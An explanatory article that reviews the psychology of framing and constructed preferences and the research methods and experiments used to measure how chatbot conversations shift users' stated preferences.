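# How AI chatbots change what users say they want, through framing and social cues

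## Stated preferences and why a conversation can change them

A stated preference is what a person says they want, value or would choose. People state preferences to chatbots while asking for help, and the reply can change what they say next even when the chatbot recommends nothing. The change can come from how the chatbot describes the options, which points it brings up, what it says somebody else wants, or signs of approval. Psychologists studied such shifts for decades before chatbots existed, using questionnaires and small bets, and their work explains why stated preferences are so often open to change in a conversation.

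*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a typical case. Someone could earn more by taking a job in a different city, but their partner would rather stay. The person asks a chatbot what to consider, and it lists considerations on both sides and leaves the decision to them. If they leaned towards the job before the exchange and towards staying after it, they may have learned something. They may also never have worked out how much the money and the relationship matter to them, and the list may have partly settled that for them.

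### Saying, choosing and valuing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers almost any liking. "I like this city" doesn't count as a preference in this sense because it compares nothing, unlike "I would rather stay than take the job."

Economists contrast stated preferences with revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states. Fiebig and Yoo describe stated preference data as what respondents say they would do in a hypothetical but realistic situation, and revealed preference data as the choices people make in actual markets. A user with a job offer states a preference by telling a chatbot "I think I'll go" and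 reveals one by signing the contract. The two can differ, and the OECD lists this "hypothetical bias" as a well-known problem of stated preference methods. For some questions, though, researchers have no practical alternative to asking. An adviser on a job offer also has to rely on what the person says, because the actual choice comes too late to inform the advice.

A value priority is more abstract than either. It is how important a person rates one value relative to their other values at a given moment. As Rahman and colleagues point out, someone who rates every value 5 therefore expresses the same priorities as someone who rates every value 3. A person's broad hierarchy of values changes slowly, over years, but the values active during a particular judgement depend on context, and these best predict the choice made at that moment. The job offer sets personal advancement against commitment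 to a partner. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses similar decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job, to set self-direction against security. Priorities and choices can change independently. News that the new employer is failing could reverse the choice without changing the priorities, and a person may come to care more about the relationship and still move.

### Reading off an answer or building one

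In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often build their preferences on the spot, from whatever the situation brings to mind, rather than reading them off a "master list". He says this happens when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as with jobs and careers. On the classical view, by contrast, a person who is asked what they want already has a complete ranking of the options and reports the highest. A badly worded question can make the report inaccurate (measurement error), but the ranking existed before the question.

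The constructive view holds that people build their preferences as they decide, rather than uncovering ones they already have. Slovic illustrates this view with the third umpire in an old baseball joke. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that they are nothing until he calls them. Simon et al. (2008) describe the research behind the constructive view, which finds that people are often unsure of their preferences, hold inconsistent ones, and change them as they decide.

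Slovic also lists ways people construct their preferences. They start from one salient number and adjust it, rely on the most prominent attribute, ignore what the options share, or add new attributes that favor one option. Each method depends on the information in front of them, so someone else who changes that information can change the preference.

The two views make different predictions. If a ranking already exists, it should not depend on how someone describes the options (description invariance) or on the method used to ask about them (procedure invariance). Two classic experiments tested these conditions.

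### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair held a safe bet with a modest prize and a long shot with a large one, at nearly the same average return. In one pair the safe bet offered a 99 percent chance to win $4 and a 1 percent chance to lose $1, and the long shot a 33 percent chance to win $16 and a 67 percent chance to lose $2:

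- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Someone with a settled ranking should ask more for the bet they had picked. But 127 of the 173 students (73 percent) put the higher price on the long shot every time they had picked the safe bet.

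Indifference does not explain the reversals, because the students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent. Carelessness does not explain them either, because one mismatch was much more common than the other. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 percent of all responses, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent. Under the best-fitting model of pure error, the two mismatches would be equally common. Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a version with real money, a roulette wheel and repeated chances to reconsider. Six of the 14 participants still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

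They argue that pricing a bet and choosing between bets draw attention to different features. Because the price and the prize are both in dollars, people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually too little. When choosing, they have no such starting point, and the better odds count for more. One participant said the long shot's value to him had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

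Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by adding incentives and having economists run the sessions, in case psychologists made people behave oddly, but they still found reversals. Researchers finally eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those conditions are mostly absent when a person is deciding whether to move to another city.

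The pattern extends beyond gambling. In a study that Slovic describes, 67 percent of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other participants filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, only 4 percent of their answers implied the same choice. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgements can also fully reverse from one task to another.

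### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave two groups of students at Stanford and in British Columbia the same choice in different words. Both groups read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first group, of 152 students, read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. The second group, of 155, read that 400 people would die for certain under one programme, while under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the certain option.

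This is framing, which means presenting the same facts or options so that some features stand out more than others. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss adds less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option, while 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman add that the frame a person adopts depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms, habits and characteristics.

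The effect has been replicated, though at a smaller size. A 2014 replication by 36 teams found an effect 53 to 67 percent as large as the original (cited in Gaines, 2025, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*). *To save or lose?* (Im and Chen, 2022) found it in all 49 countries examined, with 102,830 respondents. Joe and Leif (2013) ran a replication to address the suggestion that loose phrasing had produced the effect, and reported in *Exactly* that it persisted with precise wording.

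Gaines's own version asked 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 about reopening their state during the pandemic. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, though most other replications from that year found clear effects. The gap was larger, about 20 points, among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, but that group was too small for a firm result. These findings don't establish that people resist framing on questions they have had reason to think about. It remains hard to predict when framing will work and how strongly.

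These experiments also don't establish that people never have settled preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of gap in a person's ranking of options. Some gaps have only one resolution, which reflection or better information would uncover. Others could be resolved in more than one way, and nothing about the person determines which. Someone torn over the job offer might discover in conversation that they had wanted to stay all along. Or they might be someone who would stay after a talk that began with the partner and leave after one that began with the salary. An observer couldn't tell these cases apart from the changed answer alone.

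### From a questionnaire to a conversation

Researchers call Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding a "preference reversal", meaning that two methods of asking give opposite rankings of the same options, with nothing added in between. For example, a person might say they would rather stay, but name a pay rise smaller than the one on offer as enough to make moving worthwhile. In a choice reversal, a person answers the same question twice and picks a different option the second time, after reading or hearing something new.

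The disease problem shows neither one directly, because each respondent saw only one wording. But 72 percent chose the certain option under one wording, and 78 percent chose the gamble under the other. If the two groups were alike, those shares must overlap by at least 50 percentage points, so at least half of the people would have switched from the certain option to the gamble when the wording changed.

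An exchange with a chatbot can be split into three steps: the user's first answer, what the chatbot adds, and the user's second answer. Users often don't state their first answer, so researchers have to ask for it. The chatbot's addition can take four forms.

A chatbot can frame the decision as "turning down a promotion" or "keeping the life you have built together". It can also select which considerations to mention, for instance five points about the career and one about the partner, all of them true. Framing redescribes facts already in view, while selection changes which facts are in view, though a single reply usually does both. A chatbot can also add a third-party report of what someone else wants, such as that the partner would hate to move or would secretly be glad to. Finally, it can add a social signal of its own, such as praise for a "brave" choice or doubt about it. Third-party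 reports and the chatbot's own signals are both social cues, meaning signals about what others think, want or approve of.

Unlike explicit persuasion, none of the four requires the chatbot to argue for an outcome. It may also be sensible for users to reverse their choice after any of them, for example by deciding to stay because the partner really would hate to move.

Human advisers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Slovic cites the philosopher MacLean on doctors who inform patients, lay out the options and then ask for a decision. If patients construct their preferences during that process, the doctor helps to shape the preference that he or she then respects. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating patients.

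Unlike a questionnaire, a chatbot adapts its text to the user. Tversky and Kahneman wrote two versions of their questionnaire and knew what each respondent had read. A chatbot user who mentions salary first may get a reply about salaries, so the user's first answer helps produce the text that changes it. Rahman and colleagues guarded against this by opening every conversation in their experiment with the same message, which participants could send but not edit, though the conversations diverged after that.

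Users also draw on their own replies when they form a preference. If the chatbot asks the person with the job offer what they would miss most, they have to think of something, and their answer becomes part of what they base their preference on. Rahman and colleagues cite older findings that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, and that people who tailor a message to an audience later evaluate its subject in line with what they wrote.

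Their experiment gives some evidence that the exchange itself affects what people say they value. Of 200 US adults, 150 discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbot group shifted further towards personal values, relative to social ones, than the reading group, although the difference had almost disappeared one task later. The fixed text restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the chatbots could raise new ones, so the experiment cannot show whether the larger shift came from replying or from reading something new.

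## How a change in stated preference is measured, and what can be mistaken for one

Researchers usually measure a change in stated preference by asking the same question before and after a conversation. If someone says they would take a new job, talks to a chatbot and then says they would stay in their current one, the two answers show that their stated choice changed, but not why. The person might have answered differently the second time anyway, because they had thought about it for longer, were undecided both times, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

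### Comparing the change with a control group

To estimate how much of a change the chatbot caused, researchers need a control group: people who answer the same questions twice without the part of the conversation under test. The effect is the difference between the change in the treated group and the change in the control group:

Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

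Suppose people rate on a ten-point scale how much their partner's wishes matter, and the average rises from 5.0 to 6.2 in the treated group and from 5.1 to 5.6 in the control group. The effect is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 points. Without a control group, the researchers would have reported 1.2, including half a point that might have come from second thoughts, a news story or familiarity with the question. Subtracting the control group's change removes that half point whatever its source, provided the source would have affected both groups equally. Random assignment makes that a fair assumption.

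The formula also works for choices, with the share of people who pick an option replacing the average rating. Either way, the result is an average, so it can't show which of the people who switched did so because of the chatbot.

With random assignment, researchers could skip the first question and compare only the final answers. Asking first makes the estimate more precise, because it removes differences that existed beforehand, and it lets researchers observe reversals. But the first question may also affect the second answer, because people may stick to what they said or work out what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested for such distortions in 2021, concluded that researchers could largely dismiss them, and recommended before-and-after designs wherever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all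 with convenience samples of people fairly experienced at taking surveys.

### Unstable answers

People sometimes give different answers to the same question for no apparent reason. Suppose everyone has a settled preference, but each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being a slip. A person seems to reverse if they slip the first time only or the second time only:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

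So 18 percent of people would seem to reverse with no influence at all, or 3.6 people in a study of 20.

When people answer the same moral question repeatedly, more than ten percent of their answers can differ from their usual one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the three pairs that divided participants, an average of 12 to 14 percent of answers differed from the person's usual choice. At that rate, two answers from the same person would differ roughly a fifth of the time. On the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, 1 percent of answers or fewer differed from the usual choice. The paper also cites earlier work in which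 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their verdict on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

Haste does not seem to explain the instability. On one of the divisive pairs, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Misclicks are also unlikely, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 percent of the time. Answers were least stable when the two patients scored nearly equal under the participant's own weighting of features such as years of life gained. This matters for research on chatbots because a small influence is most likely to change a close choice, and people also reverse close choices most often without any influence. The researchers shuffled the position of the patients and the order of their features, so some of the instability may be a response to presentation.

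A control group should make as many slips as the treated group, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes the effect of slips on average. The direction of the switches also helps. If slips were the only cause, as many people would switch from moving to staying as from staying to moving, so slips alone would poorly explain nine switches towards staying and two towards moving. A study that recruits only people who lean towards the job can't use this check, because they can reverse in only one direction.

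### Regression to the mean

Recruiting people because of their first answer causes another problem, called regression to the mean. An unusually high or low answer is often partly due to chance, which tends not to repeat, so the next answer tends to be closer to the average.

Suppose 100 people rate how important salary is to them. Fifty have a settled rating of 5 and fifty have a settled rating of 7, but each answer is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The first time, about 25 people answer 4, 50 answer 6 and 25 answer 8. To test whether a chatbot moderates strong views, a researcher has the 25 who answered 8 talk to it and then rate salary again. They all have a settled rating of 7, so their second answers average about 7, a point lower than before. If the 25 who answered 4 do the same, their average rises to about 5. The chatbot appears to have moderated both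 extremes, although nobody's settled rating has changed and the average for all 100 people would still be about 6 if everyone answered again.

The same thing happens when researchers recruit everyone and afterwards report that the chatbot affected people with extreme starting views most. In both cases, researchers can correct for this by picking control participants by the same rule. Controls who first answered 8 would also answer 7 the second time, and the estimated effect would be zero.

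### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they have guessed what the researchers expect. A person who rates a job offer, reads a chatbot's enthusiastic account of it and then rates it again on the same scale could easily make such a guess. Changing an answer to please the chatbot is a different effect, called normative influence, and could happen just as easily outside a study.

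Several teams have measured demand effects by creating them on purpose. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, ran 11 standard economic tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, with about 19,000 people online. The researchers told some participants that they were expected to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and told others that they were expected to do less. If ordinary studies give weaker hints, people's uninfluenced behaviour should lie between the two results. These statements changed behaviour by 0.13 standard deviations on average. Telling participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour, which most studies don't do, had a larger effect, averaging 0.6 standard deviations and reaching 1.06 in one task.

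Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, a framing experiment, a news report on a white supremacist group's planned rally either did or did not stress the group's right to free speech. Telling respondents the purpose of the experiments beforehand did not change the results. When the researchers offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, they found differences in some experiments but none on average. They argue that online participants usually see only one version of the material, so participants would have to work out the rest of the design before they could deliberately give answers that fitted the hypothesis.

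Demand effects may also look small because participants weren't reading closely. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes this view to a researcher named Sood. If so, the small effects reflect noisy data and are weak evidence of how attentive people would behave. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* partly answers this objection. Its 2,254 participants played a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma or went through an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Those who were told the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the study was testing, so they had taken it in, but their answers stayed the same.

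The broader evidence on experimenter demand is more mixed. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. The cues moved answers towards it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The predicted range for a new study ran from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it, so demand can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to distort four well-known results by pushing participants in opposite directions in the two conditions, but could not eliminate or reverse any of them. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally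 enough to deal with it.

Demand effects are still a concern in chatbot studies. The average effect of about 0.2 is small, but so are many of the effects these studies look for. Before-and-after designs also make it easier for participants to guess what the researchers want, because they see the same question again after the conversation. A control group cancels out demand effects only if its members make similar guesses, and people who spent the interval on an unrelated puzzle have no reason to think anyone wants a new answer from them.

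### Dropout

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for the larger study, of whom 29 gave all 600 answers. The analysis covered the 52 who gave at least half. Dropout like this matters most when the people who leave differ from those who stay.

Suppose 100 people begin a study, evenly split between taking the job and staying. The chatbot keeps bringing up the partner's feelings, and 20 of those who favour the job lose patience and quit the study. Of the 80 who remain, 50 favour staying, so support for staying has risen from 50 percent to 62.5 percent even though nobody has changed their mind.

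When some people quit before giving a second answer, researchers can compare each finisher's second answer with the same person's first, so that a change in who is answering isn't mistaken for a change in preference. But if the people who quit are those whose answers the conversation would not have changed, the finishers' average change still overstates the effect on everyone who started. A control group doesn't fix this, because the people who quit a dull control conversation differ from those who quit an irritating treatment conversation. Researchers can report how many people left each group and what their first answers were, and can recalculate the result as if everyone who left had kept their first answer.

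### Changed use of the rating scale

A rating depends on what a person takes the numbers to mean. Someone considering a job in a new city might first rate the importance of their partner's wishes 8, the city 7 and the salary 6. The chatbot then describes people who gave up careers for a relationship, and the person decides to reserve high numbers for commitments like that. When asked again, they answer 6, 5 and 4. All three ratings have fallen by two points, but the person's priorities haven't changed.

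Researchers can check for this by subtracting each person's own average from their ratings. The averages here are 7 and 5, so the adjusted ratings are +1, 0 and −1 on both occasions. This corrects for a shift of the same amount in every rating, but not for a person starting to use a wider or narrower range of numbers, or coming to understand an item differently, for example by reading "security" as a steady income after a conversation about redundancy. Asking people to rank the items or choose between options avoids differences in how they use the numbers, but they may still understand an item differently.

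### Sorting people by what they chose

Psychologists overlooked another source of false change for about fifty years. In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment, in which people rate a set of objects, choose between two they rated similarly, and rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they turned down, so they adjust their liking to match the choice.

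Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading, a wider gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected objects after a choice, would appear even if preferences never changed. First ratings are imprecise, so two objects with the same rating are seldom equally liked. The choice reveals which one the person likes more. When the person rates both again, that object will probably score higher, as it would have without the choice.

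An experiment on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys illustrates how stable preferences can be mistaken for a change. Participants chose between items such as stickers or sweets. The experimenters took three items that a participant seemed to like equally, A, B and C, and offered a choice between A and B, then between the rejected item and C. Children who had turned down B picked it over C only 37 percent of the time, which looked as if they had come to like B less. But three items can be ranked in six orders, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of three: ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in only one of those. A child with stable preferences should therefore pick B about a third of the time, close to what the experimenters found.

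Chen and Risen tested the argument on 80 University of Chicago students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. Between the two rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and by 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice cannot have caused the movement in the second group, because those students had not yet chosen.

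Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reproduced the pattern in a computer simulation. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences, added random noise to each rating, and ran the experiment 10,000 times. Spreading appeared after difficult choices and hardly at all after easy ones, as the theory of discomfort predicts. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, although part of the result can be recovered, and neither the simulation nor the students' rankings depend on the proof.

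Choosing does seem to have some effect of its own. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies (2,191 participants) that had removed the artefact and found an effect of d = 0.40.

A chatbot study can repeat the original mistake even if users never make a formal choice. Suppose researchers group users by which option they argued for during the conversation, and find that those who argued for staying now rate it higher than before. Those users may already have preferred staying more than their first rating showed. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing users by the conversation they were assigned, not by what they said or chose during it.

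### What a small sample can show

Suppose 12 people discuss a decision with a chatbot and 5 of them, or 42 percent, reverse their choice. The 95 percent interval, by a standard method for proportions, runs from about 19 to 68 percent, so the chatbot could plausibly be changing the choices of a small minority of people or of most of them.

Even the lower figure is not all due to influence. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being a slip, 5 or more of 12 people would appear to reverse about one time in 20 without any influence. If the chance is 15 percent, this would happen about one time in six. Without a control group, there is no good way to tell which slip rate applies. Adding a control group of 12 would still leave much uncertainty. If 2 of them reversed, the difference between the groups would be 25 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −11 to +54.

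Small studies can also mislead when researchers report mainly statistically significant results. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) shows that these results tend to exaggerate the effect, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance in a small, noisy sample. Suppose a chatbot shifts ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, and a study compares the final ratings of two groups of 20. The estimate has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction is at least three times too large.

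The expected exaggeration depends on the study's power, its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. At 80 percent power, significant results overstate the effect by 12 percent on average. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem below 50 percent power, and below 10 percent a significant result may well point in the wrong direction. The study with two groups of 20 has roughly 10 percent power.

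Even a study with many participants can exaggerate a tiny effect or get its direction wrong. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Other research suggests that any true difference is below 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* accepts that selective reporting inflates effects but argues that these calculations are less useful than Gelman and Carlin suggest. It favors other figures, such as the smallest effect that would have been significant in a study, which is 0.6 in the chatbot example.

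Small studies are still useful. A researcher can sit with 12 people, read what each wrote to the chatbot, and ask why they changed their answer. One may say that the chatbot mentioned a drawback they had forgotten, another that it seemed to disapprove, and a third that they had misread the question the first time. A large survey would count all three as the same reversal. People's explanations of their own choices can be wrong, but researchers can use them to decide which influences to look for and which questions to reword. A few clear cases can also establish that something happens, though not how often.

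### Stronger measures

One improvement is to give the choice a consequence. Chen and Risen's students knew they would take home one of the posters they picked. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, argue that unpaid ratings may not track what people choose, and that hypothetical options, such as a holiday destination described only by its name, are often so vague that irrelevant factors sway the answers.

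Their own experiment used lotteries with real payouts. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse. The researchers picked the alternative at random, which determined whether participants would accept or reject the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery with different strengths. Those who had accepted the target earlier picked it about as often as those who had rejected it. This is consistent with the d = 0.40 that Enisman and colleagues found, because a choice with an obvious right answer gives people nothing to regret. But it suggests that choosing something does not by itself make people want it more, at least when money is at stake. Researchers can't make a participant move to another city, so to study large decisions they must use smaller stand-ins, such as how to divide a real donation.

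A delayed retest shows whether a change lasts. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the groups was short-lived, which a single question straight after the conversation would not have revealed. The control group must be retested too, since views also drift without a chatbot. Longer gaps worsen the problem of dropout.

The questions asked before and after the chatbot conversation also need to match in wording, scale and type of answer. If a study asks people to choose an option beforehand and rate the options afterwards, the change in question type could cause a preference reversal like the one Lichtenstein and Slovic found, and researchers could wrongly attribute it to the chatbot.

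The control conversation matters most for working out which part of an exchange had the effect. If the control group does nothing, or chats about the weather, its members haven't spent ten minutes thinking about the job, and they have less reason to suspect that the researchers expect a new answer. A better control is a conversation of similar length with the same chatbot about the same decision, leaving out only the element being tested. To study praise, both groups would hear the same considerations, but only one would hear that moving is brave. To study a third-party report, only one group would learn that the partner would hate to leave. Because both groups have a conversation, measuring the effect of conversation itself requires a third group that only answers the questions. Researchers also have to read the transcripts, because a chatbot writes each reply afresh and may praise someone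 in the control group.

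## How the chatbot frames the options

A chatbot that helps someone think about a job offer can frame the choice in several ways. It can present the difference in pay as a gain or a loss, by saying that moving brings in another £8,000 a year or that staying means giving up £8,000 a year. It can treat the current job as the status quo, so that the question becomes whether to leave it. It has to mention one option first, and the user may then judge the second against it. It can also tie an option to a value, for example by calling it prudent to take the higher salary or loyal to stay.

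A chatbot's reply usually mixes these and often adds new facts or a recommendation, so working out how much of an effect comes from framing takes some care.

### Classic problems in a chat window

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot give each of 1,648 people one of six classic decision problems. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and design in advance. Each participant first answered the chatbot's questions about an unrelated subject, such as music or banking, and then saw one version of one problem. Three of the problems, with 548 participants, tested for framing effects, and the other three, with 1,100, tested for status quo bias.

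The first framing problem resembles the disease problem. A hundred people are trapped in a tunnel, and one plan is described either as saving 25 of them or as leaving 75 to die. The other plan has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In the second problem, people choose between a restaurant rated 6 out of 10 and a more distant one rated 7. The distances are given either in miles (5 and 9) or in minutes by bus (12 and 22). In the third, people choose between a car and public transport for a ten-mile trip, with or without a note about how much carbon dioxide a commuter saves by switching.

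Pilli and Nallur measured each effect with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The usual benchmarks for h are the same as for d. If the two shares are equally far above and below 50 percent, an h of 0.2 means a gap of about 10 percentage points, and an h of 0.7 means a gap of about 34.

| Problem | What differed between versions | After a simple dialogue | After a complex dialogue |
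|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | Lives saved or lives lost | 0.21 (p = 0.39) | 0.73 (p = 0.001) |
| Restaurant | Miles or minutes | 0.29 (p = 0.16) | 0.14 (p = 0.55) |
| Car or public transport | With or without the emissions note | 0.23 (p = 0.39) | 0.57 (p = 0.01) |

After the simple dialogue, none of the three framings had a significant effect. After the complex one, the tunnel and transport framings did, but the restaurant framing didn't. Only 44 to 53 people saw each version after each dialogue, so an effect had to exceed about 0.4 to be significant. The restaurant effect after the simple dialogue was 0.29, close to the 0.27 in the study that Pilli and Nallur took the problem from. Their result is therefore consistent with the wording having either its usual modest effect or none.

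The transport problem doesn't strictly test framing, because one group received facts that the other didn't. People who switched to public transport may have been responding to those facts rather than to the framing. The note also overstated the yearly saving at least sixfold. It gave a commuter's saving as about 9 kg of carbon dioxide a day, or more than 21,700 kg a year, but 9 kg a day for 365 days is about 3,300 kg.

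### Naming one option as the status quo

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. In Pilli and Nallur's three status quo problems, participants divided a road safety budget between cars and highways, chose between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment, or chose between two teaching jobs. One job was at a prestigious college and offered a fair chance of a permanent post, while the other was at a college with little prestige and offered a good chance. Some participants read that one option was already in place, and others read that both were new.

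A companion paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), reports the choices. Across the simple and complex dialogues combined, 49 percent of people chose a 60/40 budget split when it was the current one, 22 percent when neither split was current, and 15 percent when a 50/50 split was. In the job choice, 71 percent chose College A when it was the current option, 56 percent when neither option was current, and 55 percent when the alternative was. The 16-point gap between the first and last of these job figures has a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 28 points, so the effect on the job choice is probably real but could be small.

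The investment problem seems to have produced no effect. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025), an earlier report from the same project with 756 participants, found that between 76 and 80 percent chose the moderate-risk investment after the simple dialogue, whichever option was current. The later paper also reports no effect. Its table of choices implies an enormous one if read literally, but two entries have probably been swapped.

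The published effect sizes for these problems can also mislead, because they compare how often people kept the first option with how often people kept the second. They are about 0.8 for the budget, 0.5 to 0.6 for the jobs and close to zero for the investments. If status quo bias made 80 percent of people keep whichever option they had, the effect size would be zero. Comparing the shares of people who chose the same option under different descriptions is a better guide.

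Even those shares may partly reflect a preference for whichever option comes first, rather than for the status quo. In the printed scripts that include a current option, it is always listed first. Pilli and Nallur swapped the order of the options only in the neutral versions.

People can also have good reasons to favour a current option. An existing budget may reflect the judgement of people who know the subject, and leaving a job has drawbacks that turning down a new offer doesn't. In the investment problem, people who had inherited a portfolio read that the taxes and fees for changing it were insignificant, which removed one such reason. This was also the only problem without an effect, though we can't tell from a single case whether the reassurance was the cause.

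A chatbot can easily introduce a status quo by accident. If someone with two new job offers mentions that they have been leaning towards the first, and the chatbot asks whether they want to "switch" to the second, it treats a passing inclination as a decision they have already made.

### Why a longer conversation might strengthen framing

In Pilli and Nallur's simple dialogue, the chatbot asked six short questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the complex one, it described a musician who performed three shows for a given fee, then a second who performed twice as many, then a third who performed as many as the second for half the first's fee. Participants had to say which musician they preferred each time and why, then remember the details of a fourth. They rated the complex dialogue as much more mentally demanding, by 0.85 standard deviations in the framing study and 1.08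 in the status quo study.

Pilli and Nallur expected this effort to strengthen the biases. On a common account of framing, people respond first to the wording they are given, and restating the problem takes some thought. Someone who reads that a plan will certainly save 25 of the 100 people in the tunnel can work out that 75 will die, and notice that the plan now sounds worse. A person who is still remembering a musician's fee has less capacity left for that step, and is more likely to decide based on the original wording.

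The results suggest but don't establish that framing effects are larger after the complex dialogue. Pilli and Nallur describe the increase as significant, but their printed confidence intervals are only about half as wide as samples of this size would normally give. One interval excludes zero even though the result's p-value is 0.16. The tunnel effect increased by 0.53 (standard interval −0.06 to 1.11) and the transport effect by 0.34 (−0.25 to 0.93), while the restaurant effect shrank. There is no sign that the harder dialogue strengthened status quo bias, since the gap in choices of the 60/40 budget fell from 37 points to 32 and the gap for College A fell from 17 to 14.

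If mental effort does strengthen framing, hurrying is probably not the reason. In the earlier report, people took an average of 76 seconds after the complex task and 54 after the simple one, and remembered the decision problem about equally well. Pilli and Nallur also mention boredom, fatigue and distraction as possible influences that their measure of effort would miss.

The complex dialogue was both harder and wordier, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of length alone. A long, easy chat about a job offer might not tire the user, but by the twentieth message they may be relying on the chatbot's latest description of the offer instead of the offer itself. The experiment didn't test this because it presented the decision problem in a single message.

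### Tying a policy to thrift

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, studied a frame that appeals to a value. They recruited 514 people online and analysed data from 336. The other 178 lost their connection, sent fewer than the required six messages or didn't finish the survey. Losing about a third of the sample this way could have substantially distorted the results. Participants rated their preference for US defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease it) to 8 (substantially increase it), talked to one of three chatbots, and rated it again.

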